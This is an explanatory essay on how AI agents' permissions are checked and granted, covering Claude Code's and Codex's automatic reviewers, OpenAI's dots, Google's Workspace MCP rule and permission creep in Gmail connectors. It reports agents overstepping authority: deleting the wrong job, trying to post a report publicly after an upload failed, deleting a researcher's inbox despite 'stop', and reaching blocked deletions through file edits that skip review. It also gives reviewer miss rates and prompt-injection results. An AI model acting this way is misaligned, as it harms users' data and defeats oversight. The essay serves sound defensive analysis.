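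Data from real use suggest the same. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't.

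To my mind — no single figure here is as persuasive as what users do to avoid prompts altogether.

As of June, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that turns off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything a program can do.

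Without automatic review, these people would often have no review. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who has turned the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### What the reviewing model sees and decides

Auto mode is now the starting mode for Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It works like this:

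1. A scanner checks the files, web pages and other results that Claude receives. If something looks like a hidden instruction, the scanner adds a warning before Claude reads it.
2. Claude proposes an action. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, as does anything that the user's own narrow rules allow.
3. Other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to a reviewing model. It first gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to lean toward blocking.
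4. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again, reasons about it and makes the final decision.
5. When the model blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The second look reduces unnecessary blocks. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 actions by its own employees, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%.

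The reviewing model reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier calls, because attackers can hide instructions in them. But this means the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If Claude emails an address the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't check whether the address came from the dentist's message or Claude made it up.

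More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data or sending it to a service the user never specified. The reviewer also decides what the user authorized, and it treats anything Claude chose as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the assistant picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block that deletion, because the user may have meant a different job. The same problem arises when a user says "cancel my appointment" and has two on the calendar.

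Codex starts in a sandbox, a confined area where it can work without asking permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent reviews requests to go outside it, for example to reach a blocked network address, edit files elsewhere or open a new website. Turning on this review changes only who answers the requests, not the size of the sandbox.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
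|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | File reads, searches, edits inside the project folder and actions the user's narrow rules allow | Actions that the sandbox and current policy already allow |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the assistant's tool calls | The same, plus the assistant's visible updates and relevant tool results |
| What happens after repeated refusals | After three in a row or 20 in a session, manual approval returns | After three in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops its current turn |

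Codex's reviewer can read tool results and occasionally look things up, so it could in principle trace an email address back to the dentist's message. But that access means a hostile message could influence the reviewer as well as the assistant. Anthropic found that its reviewer became worse at catching actions that went too far when it was given the assistant's messages and tool results.

When the automatic reviewer in Codex refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Users who still want the action have to change the mode or the policy, or do it themselves.

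OpenAI argues that a second agent should review actions because training rewards the main agent for completing tasks, so it may treat a boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a particular action should run. That is a good reason to separate the two jobs, though both models come from the same company and may miss the same problems.

### What the reviewers miss

According to Anthropic, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The first figure rests on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be quite different. Anthropic says the reviewer usually detected the danger in the actions it missed, but wrongly treated them as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorize overwriting its history.

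*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests about running and maintaining software. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which items it covers, how much the action could affect or how risky it is. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct one.

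Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One reason was that 36.8% of all actions were file edits inside the project, which skip review. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, Claude often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions the reviewer judged, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

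Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. However, that exercise used malicious actions rather than the vague instructions in AmPermBench, which are probably the more common problem in everyday use.

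OpenAI reports that its reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the assistant went too far, and 99.3% of those involving three kinds of prompt injection. The second figure drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses weren't serious. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and warn that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it.

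In a comparison commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI's results show the effect of a reviewer more clearly. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated.

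Willison responded that he would love to believe Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley describes an attack published in late August that worked in three or four of every five attempts, though the tests were very small.

A reviewer also can't do much about a user's own bad instructions. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access such defenses leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction came from the user. This is mostly as it should be, since an assistant that overrules its user isn't very useful. But the reviewer may do little to protect someone who pastes in a scammer's instructions.

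### From code to email

Coding tools have advantages that a consumer assistant lacks. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route for four of those seven and asked the user about only three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. An email assistant has no comparable sandbox for its most important actions, because a sent message immediately reaches someone else. Anthropic lets edits inside a project skip review partly because programmers can check them through version control, which has no equivalent for sent email.

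The case against permission prompts is also weaker for consumers, who see fewer of them and rarely have to judge a shell command. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people without software backgrounds, in which asking before every action blocked slightly more overreach than automatic review did.

The best argument for automatic review in consumer products is probably that it lets assistants do tasks that would be impractical if the user had to approve every step. Few people want to approve each of 40 searches for a cheaper internet plan, and an assistant that watches prices overnight can't wait for the user to wake up and answer. A reviewer can also block a harmful workaround. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public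 code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A consumer assistant could similarly try to post a tax return on a public site after a private upload failed.

Anthropic's published data on auto mode cover only Claude Code, not the other Claude apps that now use it. In its browser guide, Anthropic describes automatic approval as the default in the Cowork side panel, but advises users to stay close or consider manual approval for work involving "money, messages sent as you, important files". Many of the tasks people would want a personal assistant to do fall into these categories.

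### Dots: an assistant that keeps working

OpenAI introduced dots on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents", meaning that they keep working between conversations. Since December 2, they have been available worldwide on the $20-a-month Plus plan and more expensive plans. OpenAI launched them in response to rivals including Meta's Muse and Instinct, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites TechCrunch. People who run OpenClaw have to set more of the limits themselves.

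A dot has its own computer and uses the apps its user connects. The user gives it goals and defines what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

An example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* shows that the company wants a dot to look for opportunities itself but get the user's approval before making a claim in the user's name. The dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and checks the store's price-match policy, but it starts a refund request only once the user approves.

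**Signing in.** With the user's approval, a dot can log in to websites using passwords saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's password manager. OpenAI says the model doesn't see passwords from 1Password. Once approved, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). As with other assistants that work through a browser, OAuth scopes don't limit what the dot can do on the site. Xcelcor recommends checking which websites the dot may open before approving a login.

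**Buying.** The rules are stricter for ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13 for eligible Plus and Pro users in the United States. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and confirms with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says this check applies to every purchase. The payment network then issues a substitute for the card number, so neither the shop nor the dot receives the real one.

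The user therefore sets the spending limit one purchase at a time. That may change. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, which would make a cap on total spending much more important. There may also be a gap in protection today if a dot signs in to a shop that already has the user's card on file. The Wallet's safeguards alone wouldn't cover that payment, so the user would depend on OpenAI's other checks and on the shop.

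**Sending messages.** *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can use the mail accounts its user connects, and that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses. Separate addresses could help recipients tell the assistant's messages from the user's. They would also let strangers write directly to the assistant, including strangers who hide instructions in their messages.

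ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks already create a similar opening, because they can start when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives. Someone outside the household can therefore trigger one by sending an email. OpenAI says that a task can reach only the connected account and information its existing permissions allow, and that it pauses if an action needs approval. The protection this pause provides depends on which actions the user has approved in advance.

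An activity view shows what a dot is doing, what it has finished and what it is still monitoring, and lets the user delete tasks. Deleting a task may not sign the dot out of the websites it used, so a user who wants to withdraw access should also clear the cookies and disconnect the apps.

Users have reason to check the activity view fairly often. 凤凰网 also cites a TechCrunch report on ShellBench, a test of everyday assistant tasks based on more than 10 million anonymized interactions, in which the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time. A failure may not harm anyone, but when an assistant works unattended, its user may not realize that a task, such as getting a refund, was never completed.

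### The assistant that deleted a researcher's email

According to Yan, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Her instruction was only text, and nothing outside the model enforced it. A setting such as Claude's "Always ask", applied by software to the deletion tool, would have held each deletion until she answered. A read-only Gmail token would have made deletion impossible. Automatic review might also have helped, since Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages, including instructions like hers, but the AmPermBench results are a reason not to rely on it.

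She also needed a way to stop the agent that didn't depend on it following instructions. A "stop" message goes to the same model that has just failed to follow one. Ending the program or revoking its access works whatever the model does, provided the user can get to the right control before the agent empties the inbox.

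## Letting the company that holds the data set the terms

Revoking an assistant's token cuts off its access even if the assistant ignores its user, because the company that holds the data decides whether to accept each request. For the same reason, that company can block an assistant the user wants to keep.

One argument for giving the data holder this power is that access to a mailbox affects others besides its owner. A dentist who emails a patient never agreed to let the patient's assistant read the message, and an assistant that makes a million requests a day puts a load on Google's servers even if its users have consented. Data holders have also long set conditions in addition to the user's consent. Google, for example, prohibits outside companies from selling Workspace users' data or using it for advertising.

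The opposing view is that people should choose who acts for them. Someone who hires a secretary to answer their mail doesn't need the post office to approve the candidate. A company that holds the data and makes its own assistant also has a commercial reason to keep good competitors out.

### Google's rule for Workspace

On November 24, 2026, Google made its MCP servers generally available for eight Workspace services: Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks (Google, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). Google also published the Workspace AI Tools Addendum, which adds to the terms developers accept when they use its programming interfaces. A tool driven by an AI agent or model "must use a Google MCP" (clause quoted in Smith, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, 2026). The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027.

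Until then, assistants can use Google's REST interfaces, the older route that Gmail and the other services offer to all kinds of software. Those interfaces will still work for assistants after February, but using them directly will break Google's terms. Google will hold assistants that do so to its standard usage limits, even if the developer has paid for more. It can also restrict a tool's access or suspend the developer's account.

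Google offers a command-line tool as a second approved route, for assistants that work in a terminal on the user's computer or in a sandbox.

### Who counts as an agent

The addendum covers AI agents, the software "harness" around a model, and any service that uses a model. Smith thinks this plausibly includes a personal script that passes someone's inbox to a language model. Connectors, proxies and command-line tools count as ways of accessing Workspace, so a developer probably can't avoid the rule by going through another company's software. The addendum doesn't change anything for a nightly backup program that doesn't use AI.

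The rule applies regardless of how much an assistant can do. It covers both a model that sorts newsletters with read-only access and a personal agent that sends email while its user sleeps.

Developers identify their assistants as AI agents by ticking a box, "Use this client for an AI-powered agent", when they register with Google. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* explains that the server rejects requests from clients registered without this setting. A developer whose assistant uses only the REST interfaces could leave the box unticked, which is presumably why the addendum also forbids disguising an agent as something else.

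It is easier for people to connect an assistant to their own account. Google provides a one-page setup that registers an app for a single Google account without requiring verification, so people can use an assistant that Google has never reviewed, as long as it supports MCP. But they have to create a project in Google's developer console and copy credentials into the assistant, which will put most people off.

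### What the Gmail server can do

Two days after the launch, Smith found that the Gmail server could search and read mail, create drafts, manage labels, and move messages to the trash or spam. It couldn't send, reply, forward or edit a draft. Google had built tools for those actions but reserved them for partners, without saying who qualified. If a user asked for a change to a draft, the assistant had to write a second one and leave the first in the mailbox.

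That restriction seems to have ended almost immediately. On November 27, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that the additions included sending, replying and forwarding. Google's setup page now lists all three, along with a tool for editing drafts, and doesn't mention partners.

The list still has no tool for permanently deleting email. An agent confined to this server could only have moved the safety researcher's messages to the trash, where she could have recovered them. The list also has no tool for downloading attachments.

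### One user, two assistants

Suppose a user connected both Claude and a small developer's assistant on November 26 and granted each the same scopes. The user asks both to reply to the dentist, move the appointment, file last year's invoice in a tax folder, and share it with an accountant.

| Task | Claude | Independent assistant, November 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dentist's email | Yes | Yes |
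| Send the reply | Yes | No, it can only leave a draft |
| Move the appointment | Yes | Yes |
| Move the invoice to the tax folder | Yes | No |
| Share the invoice | Yes | No |

The user gave both assistants the same permission. Gmail's scope for composing mail covers sending, so the independent assistant had permission to send the reply, but Google's server provided no tool for sending. The assistant's developer could still have used the REST interfaces in November, but from February doing so would break Google's terms.

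Today the independent assistant should be able to send the reply too. Smith found the gaps in Drive on November 26, and it is unclear how long they will last. A Google spokesperson has said the company is working to close the gap between the MCP servers and the REST interfaces. Smith inferred that Anthropic has partner access from what its connector offers, since Google hadn't published a list of partners.

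A reasonable security argument for starting with a few partners is that Google can check that they handle a powerful tool properly before it lets everyone use it. But a small developer can't meet a standard that Google hasn't published, and users can't tell from the consent page that one assistant will be able to do less than another.

Google already has a better way to decide which tools an assistant gets. Each server that requests approvals has a main address, which offers every tool to assistants that can display Google's approval forms, and a fallback address, which offers fewer tools to those that can't. Any developer can qualify for the main address by building support for the forms.

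### What the servers add to security

The approval forms are probably the best reason for the new rule. Through the REST interfaces, Gmail sends a message for any assistant whose token includes the sending scope, so the user depends on the assistant's maker to ask first. Google's MCP servers ask for confirmation themselves before sensitive actions:

- sending email
- changing shared calendar events
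- updating or trashing files
- accessing shared data

A confirmation from the company that holds the data could matter a great deal when an assistant no longer asks for approval by default. If Claude's automatic reviewer wrongly lets an email through, a confirmation from Google would give the user another chance to stop it. The user's approval also can't override a block set by an employer's administrator.

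The protection depends on the assistant's own software, which passes the user's answer to Google. Google has to trust that the software showed the form to a person and didn't fill it in itself. Google also suggests that developers cut back their own general prompts where its forms would duplicate them. That should reduce approval fatigue, but it leaves fewer checks if a form fails to appear.

The servers don't stop prompt injection, either. Google requires developers to screen for such attacks with Google's own filter or another that they document for users. It also recommends against asking an assistant to process email from unverified sources, which is hard to follow for anyone whose address is public.

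Google also gives reasons that have less to do with mistakes by a model. In May, it cited abuse of its interfaces and "unintended large-scale data egress", or data leaving its systems. In November, it added that the new tools cost less to run, partly because they return summaries instead of raw data. Summaries could also reduce how much of a user's mail outside companies receive, though assistants can still fetch whole threads.

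### Keeping data and training on it

The addendum limits what an assistant's maker may do with data after fetching it. According to Smith, the main limits are these:

- The maker may process Workspace data only for active tasks that the user has authorized.
- It must delete the data when the user disconnects.
- It may not use the data for training, fine-tuning, evaluation or distillation, or to build a product that competes with Workspace.
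- Google can impose a 30-day limit on keeping "Google Technical Information", which includes search indexes, user profiles and an assistant's memory built from Workspace data.

The 30-day limit would affect how much a personal assistant remembers, which is what people notice most about it. An assistant that indexes a mailbox to answer questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild the index every month or give it up.

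These limits protect users better than a consent page does, because few people would think to ask about indexes or distillation. Google can also require audits, which an individual user can't. But the ban on evaluation may make it harder for companies to learn how their automatic reviewers perform on email, because they would now need to find real mail for testing somewhere other than Workspace.

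Google seems to hold its own consumer assistant to looser standards. It trains on excerpts that Gemini takes from connected mail and keeps them after the user disconnects Workspace, which would break the addendum if an outside company did it. The Google spokesperson said that the company's own agents are subject to the same rules, and cited as an example an agent for business customers that it introduced in October. That may be true of the route the agents take and the number of requests they can make, but it's hard to see how it could be true of training in the Gemini app.

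### The complaints, and the price

The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from developers and business customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, relays several of the complaints:

- Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard, has an agent from the startup Instinct sort his Gmail and uses Claude to draft replies. He warned that Google could drive away its power users, and he worries that its own agents will get privileges that nobody else's do.
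- Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that the firm might have to leave Gmail. It has built its own agents for jobs such as forwarding travel receipts.
- Peter Liu, a co-founder of the financial software company Compound, has to rebuild the connector that brings in his customers' calendars. He thinks Google wants everyone on MCP so that it can constrain what agents do.

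Liu is surely right about the effect, since the servers are meant to confirm and block actions. Whether the constraints are fair depends on how Google uses them. Google opened the sending tools within days of the launch, which is a good sign, but nothing in the published terms appears to stop it from reserving the next useful tool for partners.

From April 1, 2027, Google will also charge heavy users. The free tier allows up to 5,000 MCP requests a day for each app in a developer's project. Developers who need more will pay between $0.10 and $0.50 per 1,000 requests, starting with the first request, with volume discounts. Google told The Information that more than 99% of active developers using agents with Workspace would stay within the free tier.

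That figure counts developers, and most people presumably use assistants made by a few large companies. If each user's assistant made 50 Gmail requests a day, the free tier would cover 100 users. Beyond that, each user would cost the developer between 15 and 75 cents a month before discounts. A company that charges $20 a month can absorb this fairly easily, but it would be harder for one that offers its assistant for free. Even if Google charges its own agents the same fees, the money will stay within the company.

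The rule may also push some assistants to use Gmail through a browser, a riskier route where Google's approval forms wouldn't appear. The addendum is part of the terms for Google's programming interfaces, so it may not apply to browser use.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in federal court in California under laws against computer fraud. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop from inside a user's Amazon account. Amazon said that Perplexity had kept entering customers' accounts after Amazon told it to stop, and had made the assistant look like an ordinary Chrome browser.

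Perplexity answered that an assistant works for its user and should have the same permissions as the user. It also accused Amazon of wanting people to see advertisements that an assistant would skip. Amazon argued that an outside company that makes purchases for people should identify itself and respect a shop's decision not to take part.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had permission from the users but no authorization from Amazon. Her ruling was a preliminary judgment about which side was likely to win, so it didn't settle the case. The appeals court put her order on hold later that month.

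The same appeals court had faced a similar question in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that entered people's Facebook accounts with their permission. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can ban the visitor even though the friend lent the key.

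The comparison works well for an assistant that hides its identity or puts other customers at risk. It is less convincing when a shop objects mainly because the assistant ignores its ads or was made by a competitor. But once a service has refused access, this reasoning doesn't depend much on whether the service did so for security or money.

Other companies have since blocked assistants without waiting for the courts. Parekh notes that Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, from its store in September 2026, while Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, let it in. Large banks began blocking AI agents from customers' accounts in October. By late November Amazon and Meta were in talks. Parekh sees such blocks mainly as opening bids in a negotiation over who gets paid. If he is right, some users will regain their choice of assistant, but only after its maker has reached a deal with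 the shop.

### Access to Android in Europe

European law gives regulators a say in some of these decisions. The Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest technology platforms, requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants that compete with Gemini. Such proceedings set out what a company must do and don't require the Commission to find that it has broken the law.

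The law still lets Google take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of Android, but Google has to justify them. In the American case, Amazon could show that Perplexity lacked authorization by pointing to its own refusal. The European approach is better suited to platforms whose owners also make an assistant, because it separates real security limits from limits that merely favor the owner's product.

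In 2023 the Commission decided not to bring Gmail under the Act, although it had enough users to qualify. Someone in Italy who prefers Claude to Gemini may therefore be able to rely on the Act when Google restricts Claude on an Android phone, but not when Google restricts what Claude can do with their Gmail.

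## Whether access grows beyond what was granted

An assistant can't widen its own access token, because only the data holder issues one, so access in that sense doesn't grow unless the user agrees. But few people think in terms of tokens, and what an assistant can do with a connected account may still grow. Someone who connected Gmail to Claude in June 2026 to search old mail and write drafts had, by late August, an assistant that could also send messages from their address, probably without Google asking them for permission again.

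Four different processes can leave an assistant with more access than its user had in mind:

- **Asking for too much at the start.** The maker requests permissions that the product doesn't use.
- **Gaining permissions through updates.** A new version requests more than the old one did, and the user or the system lets it through.
- **Keeping access after use has stopped.** The user forgets about a connection that still works.
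- **Gaining new powers under an old grant.** The permission stays the same, but the product starts to do something new with it.

Researchers were measuring excessive requests and growth through updates on phones long before people connected assistants to their email.

### What happened on phones

Early versions of Android showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app, and users had to accept the whole list or do without the app. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool called Stowaway that checked whether apps needed every permission they requested. It identified the system functions that an app's code called and compared the permissions those functions required with the ones the app requested. About a third of the 940 apps tested requested at least one permission they didn't need. Felt and colleagues saw these mostly as honest mistakes.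 Developers seemed to be trying to request only what they needed, but Android's documentation often didn't tell them what that was.

*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) tracked 237 popular apps across 1,703 versions. The apps tended to add permissions over time, and a growing share of them held permissions they didn't use.

In *How Do Apps Evolve in Their Permission Requests?*, Calciati and Gorla (2017) found the same upward trend in more than 14,000 releases of 227 apps. Many of the new permissions went unused in the release that first requested them. But when the researchers examined cases by hand, they found that incomplete information could cause errors in popular tools for detecting over-privilege, so the exact percentages in this literature are somewhat uncertain.

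Android apps can also gain permissions without asking, because Android groups related permissions and the user's answer to one request can apply to later requests in the same group. For example, the SMS group contains separate permissions for reading and sending text messages. If a user lets a backup app read their texts and a later version adds the permission to send them, the developer has to declare the new permission, but Android grants it without a prompt because the user has already approved one from that group.

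Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) studied this mechanism in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android Apps*. They point out that phones install most updates automatically, so the user may never get a chance to object.

This kind of growth is even harder to detect with Gmail's scope for composing mail. An assistant that only wrote drafts can begin sending mail without any change to its grant, whereas on Android a researcher comparing two versions of an app can at least see when the permission to send texts appears.

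### What Apple and Google changed

Apple and Google both moved permission decisions closer to the moment of use. By 2012, iOS had separate prompts for access to contacts, calendars and photos. Android 6 added similar prompts in 2015, along with settings for withdrawing a permission later. In 2019, Apple let users share their location with an app once, and in 2020, Android 11 added one-time grants for location, the camera and the microphone. Android 11 also started resetting the permissions of apps that the user hadn't opened for a few months, which Google later extended to phones running older versions.

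There is decent evidence that the prompts changed what apps could reach. *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 Android users for six weeks. The users accepted 84% of requests, and refusal rates ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone. Under the old system, users could keep an app away from their microphone only by giving up the app.

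That study doesn't show that developers began to request less access, and the prompts didn't close the gap that permission groups leave. Automatic reset clearly limits how long a forgotten app keeps its access, but its benefit is also hard to measure because nobody can easily observe the misuse it prevents.

### The battery monitor that could open the door

Smart homes had a different problem, one closer to that of assistants. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined the source code of 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. More than 55% had more access than they needed because the platform's permissions were too broad. For example, an app that only needed to lock a door was also allowed to unlock it.

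SmartThings also gave an app full access to a device even if the app had requested only one of the device's functions. An app that asked to read a smart lock's battery level could therefore control the lock. To demonstrate the danger, the researchers built an app that looked like a battery monitor and stole the door code when the user set one.

Better documentation could have helped the Android developers in the Stowaway study, but it would have done little for a developer writing a benign battery monitor for SmartThings, because the platform offered no narrower permission to request.

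### How much assistants request

Far fewer studies have measured excess access in AI assistants. *MiniScope*, by Zhu and colleagues, is the closest equivalent to the Stowaway study. It found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors with more access than their advertised tools needed. The excess was avoidable because Google and the other services already offered a narrower combination of scopes.

Developers can't always avoid requesting more access than they need. In early August 2026, Google listed nine tools for its Gmail MCP server, which could search and read mail, create drafts and handle labels, but not send mail. Google nevertheless told developers to request `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending. Like the battery monitor's developer, anyone who wanted the drafting tool had to accept a more dangerous permission too.

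Other papers treat excess access as a consequence of the design and don't measure how much access real assistants hold and never use. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues say in *PAuth* that OAuth's broad grants will "inevitably" produce over-privileged agents, and Sharma and Grossman argue that current systems work on an "all-or-nothing basis". That description is too strong for connectors, because a user can often allow reading without sending.

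A Stowaway-style count hardly makes sense for an assistant that works in the user's browser, because there may be no list of requested permissions to compare.

### How Claude came to send email

Claude's Gmail connector is the best-documented case of an assistant gaining a new capability under a permission the user had already granted, although Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about some of the steps.

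In December 2025, Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* said Claude couldn't create or modify emails, but its page for the Gmail connector, *Claude for Gmail* (2025), offered help with composing drafts that same month. At the start of May 2026, Anthropic still described most of its own connectors, including Google's, as read-only. By late July, that description was wrong for Gmail. *Gmail Connector Risk*, a listing by the security company PromptArmor, showed five tools, including one that created drafts but none that could send email.

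Then the list grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What Claude could do with a connected Gmail account |
|---|---|
| July 26 | Search and read mail, list labels and drafts, create drafts |
| August 18 | Send, reply and forward, with approval by default |
| October 21 | Supply mail to Claude Duet, a new app that prepares a briefing each morning |
| By November 27 | Open attachments of up to about 12 MB, and send without asking in Auto mode |
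| By December 3 | Use 24 tools, including ones that trash messages and create filters |

The August date comes from *Claude Gmail and Google Drive Connectors* (2026), an account of the announcement by the software company Powerdrill. The date is consistent with what Choubey wrote four days earlier in *Is it safe to connect Claude to Gmail?* (2026), that users still had to send every email by hand. The December list comes from *Gmail*, Anthropic's directory page for the connector.

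### Whether existing users had to agree again

Users who had already connected Gmail probably didn't have to grant new permission when Claude gained the ability to send email. Before that change, O'Callaghan wrote in *Claude Gmail integration* that Google's consent page already mentioned permission to send email. Anthropic explained at the time that it hadn't turned sending on. A user who had approved that page had therefore given Claude's software a token that could send email, and Anthropic only had to add a tool that used it. Anthropic describes no extra consent step for people who had connected earlier.

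The connector seems to have passed from Anthropic to Google. Anthropic labeled the 2025 version as its own work, while PromptArmor names Google as the author of a version added in March 2026. If Anthropic made users reconnect then, they would have seen a consent page, but that was five months before Claude could send.

Some of the newer tools probably did require users to grant new permission. Google puts changes to filters under a separate scope for mail settings, and moving messages to the trash requires `gmail.modify`. One version of the setup page for Google's Gmail server lists that scope too. Someone who connected Gmail in June may therefore have had to return to Google's consent page before Claude could file newsletters automatically, but not before it could email other people, such as their employer.

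Outlook users got more protection. On July 7, Anthropic added tools to its Microsoft 365 connector that can send email and change files. Before anyone in an organization could use them, administrators had to consent to updated permissions at Microsoft and enable the tools in Claude. Anthropic had made much the same improvement to both connectors within six weeks, but the old Microsoft grant apparently didn't cover the new tools, so Microsoft's system required new consent.

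Anthropic has a reasonable defense of the Gmail change. It announced the new capability publicly, and news sites covered it right away. Android Authority's *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail* (2026) explained that Claude could previously summarize messages but not respond to them. Despite its headline, Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* confirmed that Claude asked for approval before each email by default. A second consent page would also only have repeated what the first one said about sending.

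The weak point is that, besides Google's page, users had Anthropic's assurance that Claude wouldn't use the permission to send, and some presumably clicked "Allow" for that reason. When the assurance changed, so did the basis of their decision. Anthropic could have left the sending tools on "Blocked" for existing users until they chose otherwise, but it set them to "Needs approval". That default was cautious in August but became less so in late October, when Auto mode started to replace those approvals on most paid plans.

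No single step is outrageous, but together they could turn an assistant that drafted replies in June into one that might send them unprompted in November. To notice, the user would have had to follow several help pages and announcements, because the official release notes never mentioned the August change.

### New uses without new tools

A product can also use access that a user granted earlier for a new purpose. According to *How to Connect Gmail to Claude* (Timms, 2026), Claude Duet uses the connectors already on a person's account to brief them each morning and draft replies, and it asks before it sends anything. Users have to start using Duet first, but someone who connected Gmail for occasional questions may not have expected an assistant to go through their inbox every day.

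The calendar connection has widened in a similar way. Anthropic promises that Claude looks at connected data only when the user explicitly asks for something that requires it. At the end of the same list, Anthropic adds that Claude Meetings, which joins video calls and takes notes, also uses the Google Calendar connection and "works differently from the above". Meetings is for workplace plans, so most home users won't encounter it. But the promise someone read when they connected their calendar doesn't cover every product that now uses that connection.

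Claude's access to email attachments also grew, though this was a smaller change. At the end of October, Anthropic said that Claude could see an attachment's details but not its contents. Four weeks later, it could open the files. The permission to read mail had presumably covered attachments all along. If the dentist had attached last year's invoice to an email, Claude could now read it, which is useful. But attackers can hide instructions in a PDF as easily as in the body of an email, so this change also gives them another way to attack.

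### Access that outlasts its use

Phones now withdraw permissions from apps that people have stopped opening, but users mostly have to remember to remove connections to assistants themselves. Choubey warns that a tool someone authorized six months ago and then abandoned can still hold a working token. His employer, Composio, benefits from this concern because it sells a service for managing such connections, but the warning is largely sound.

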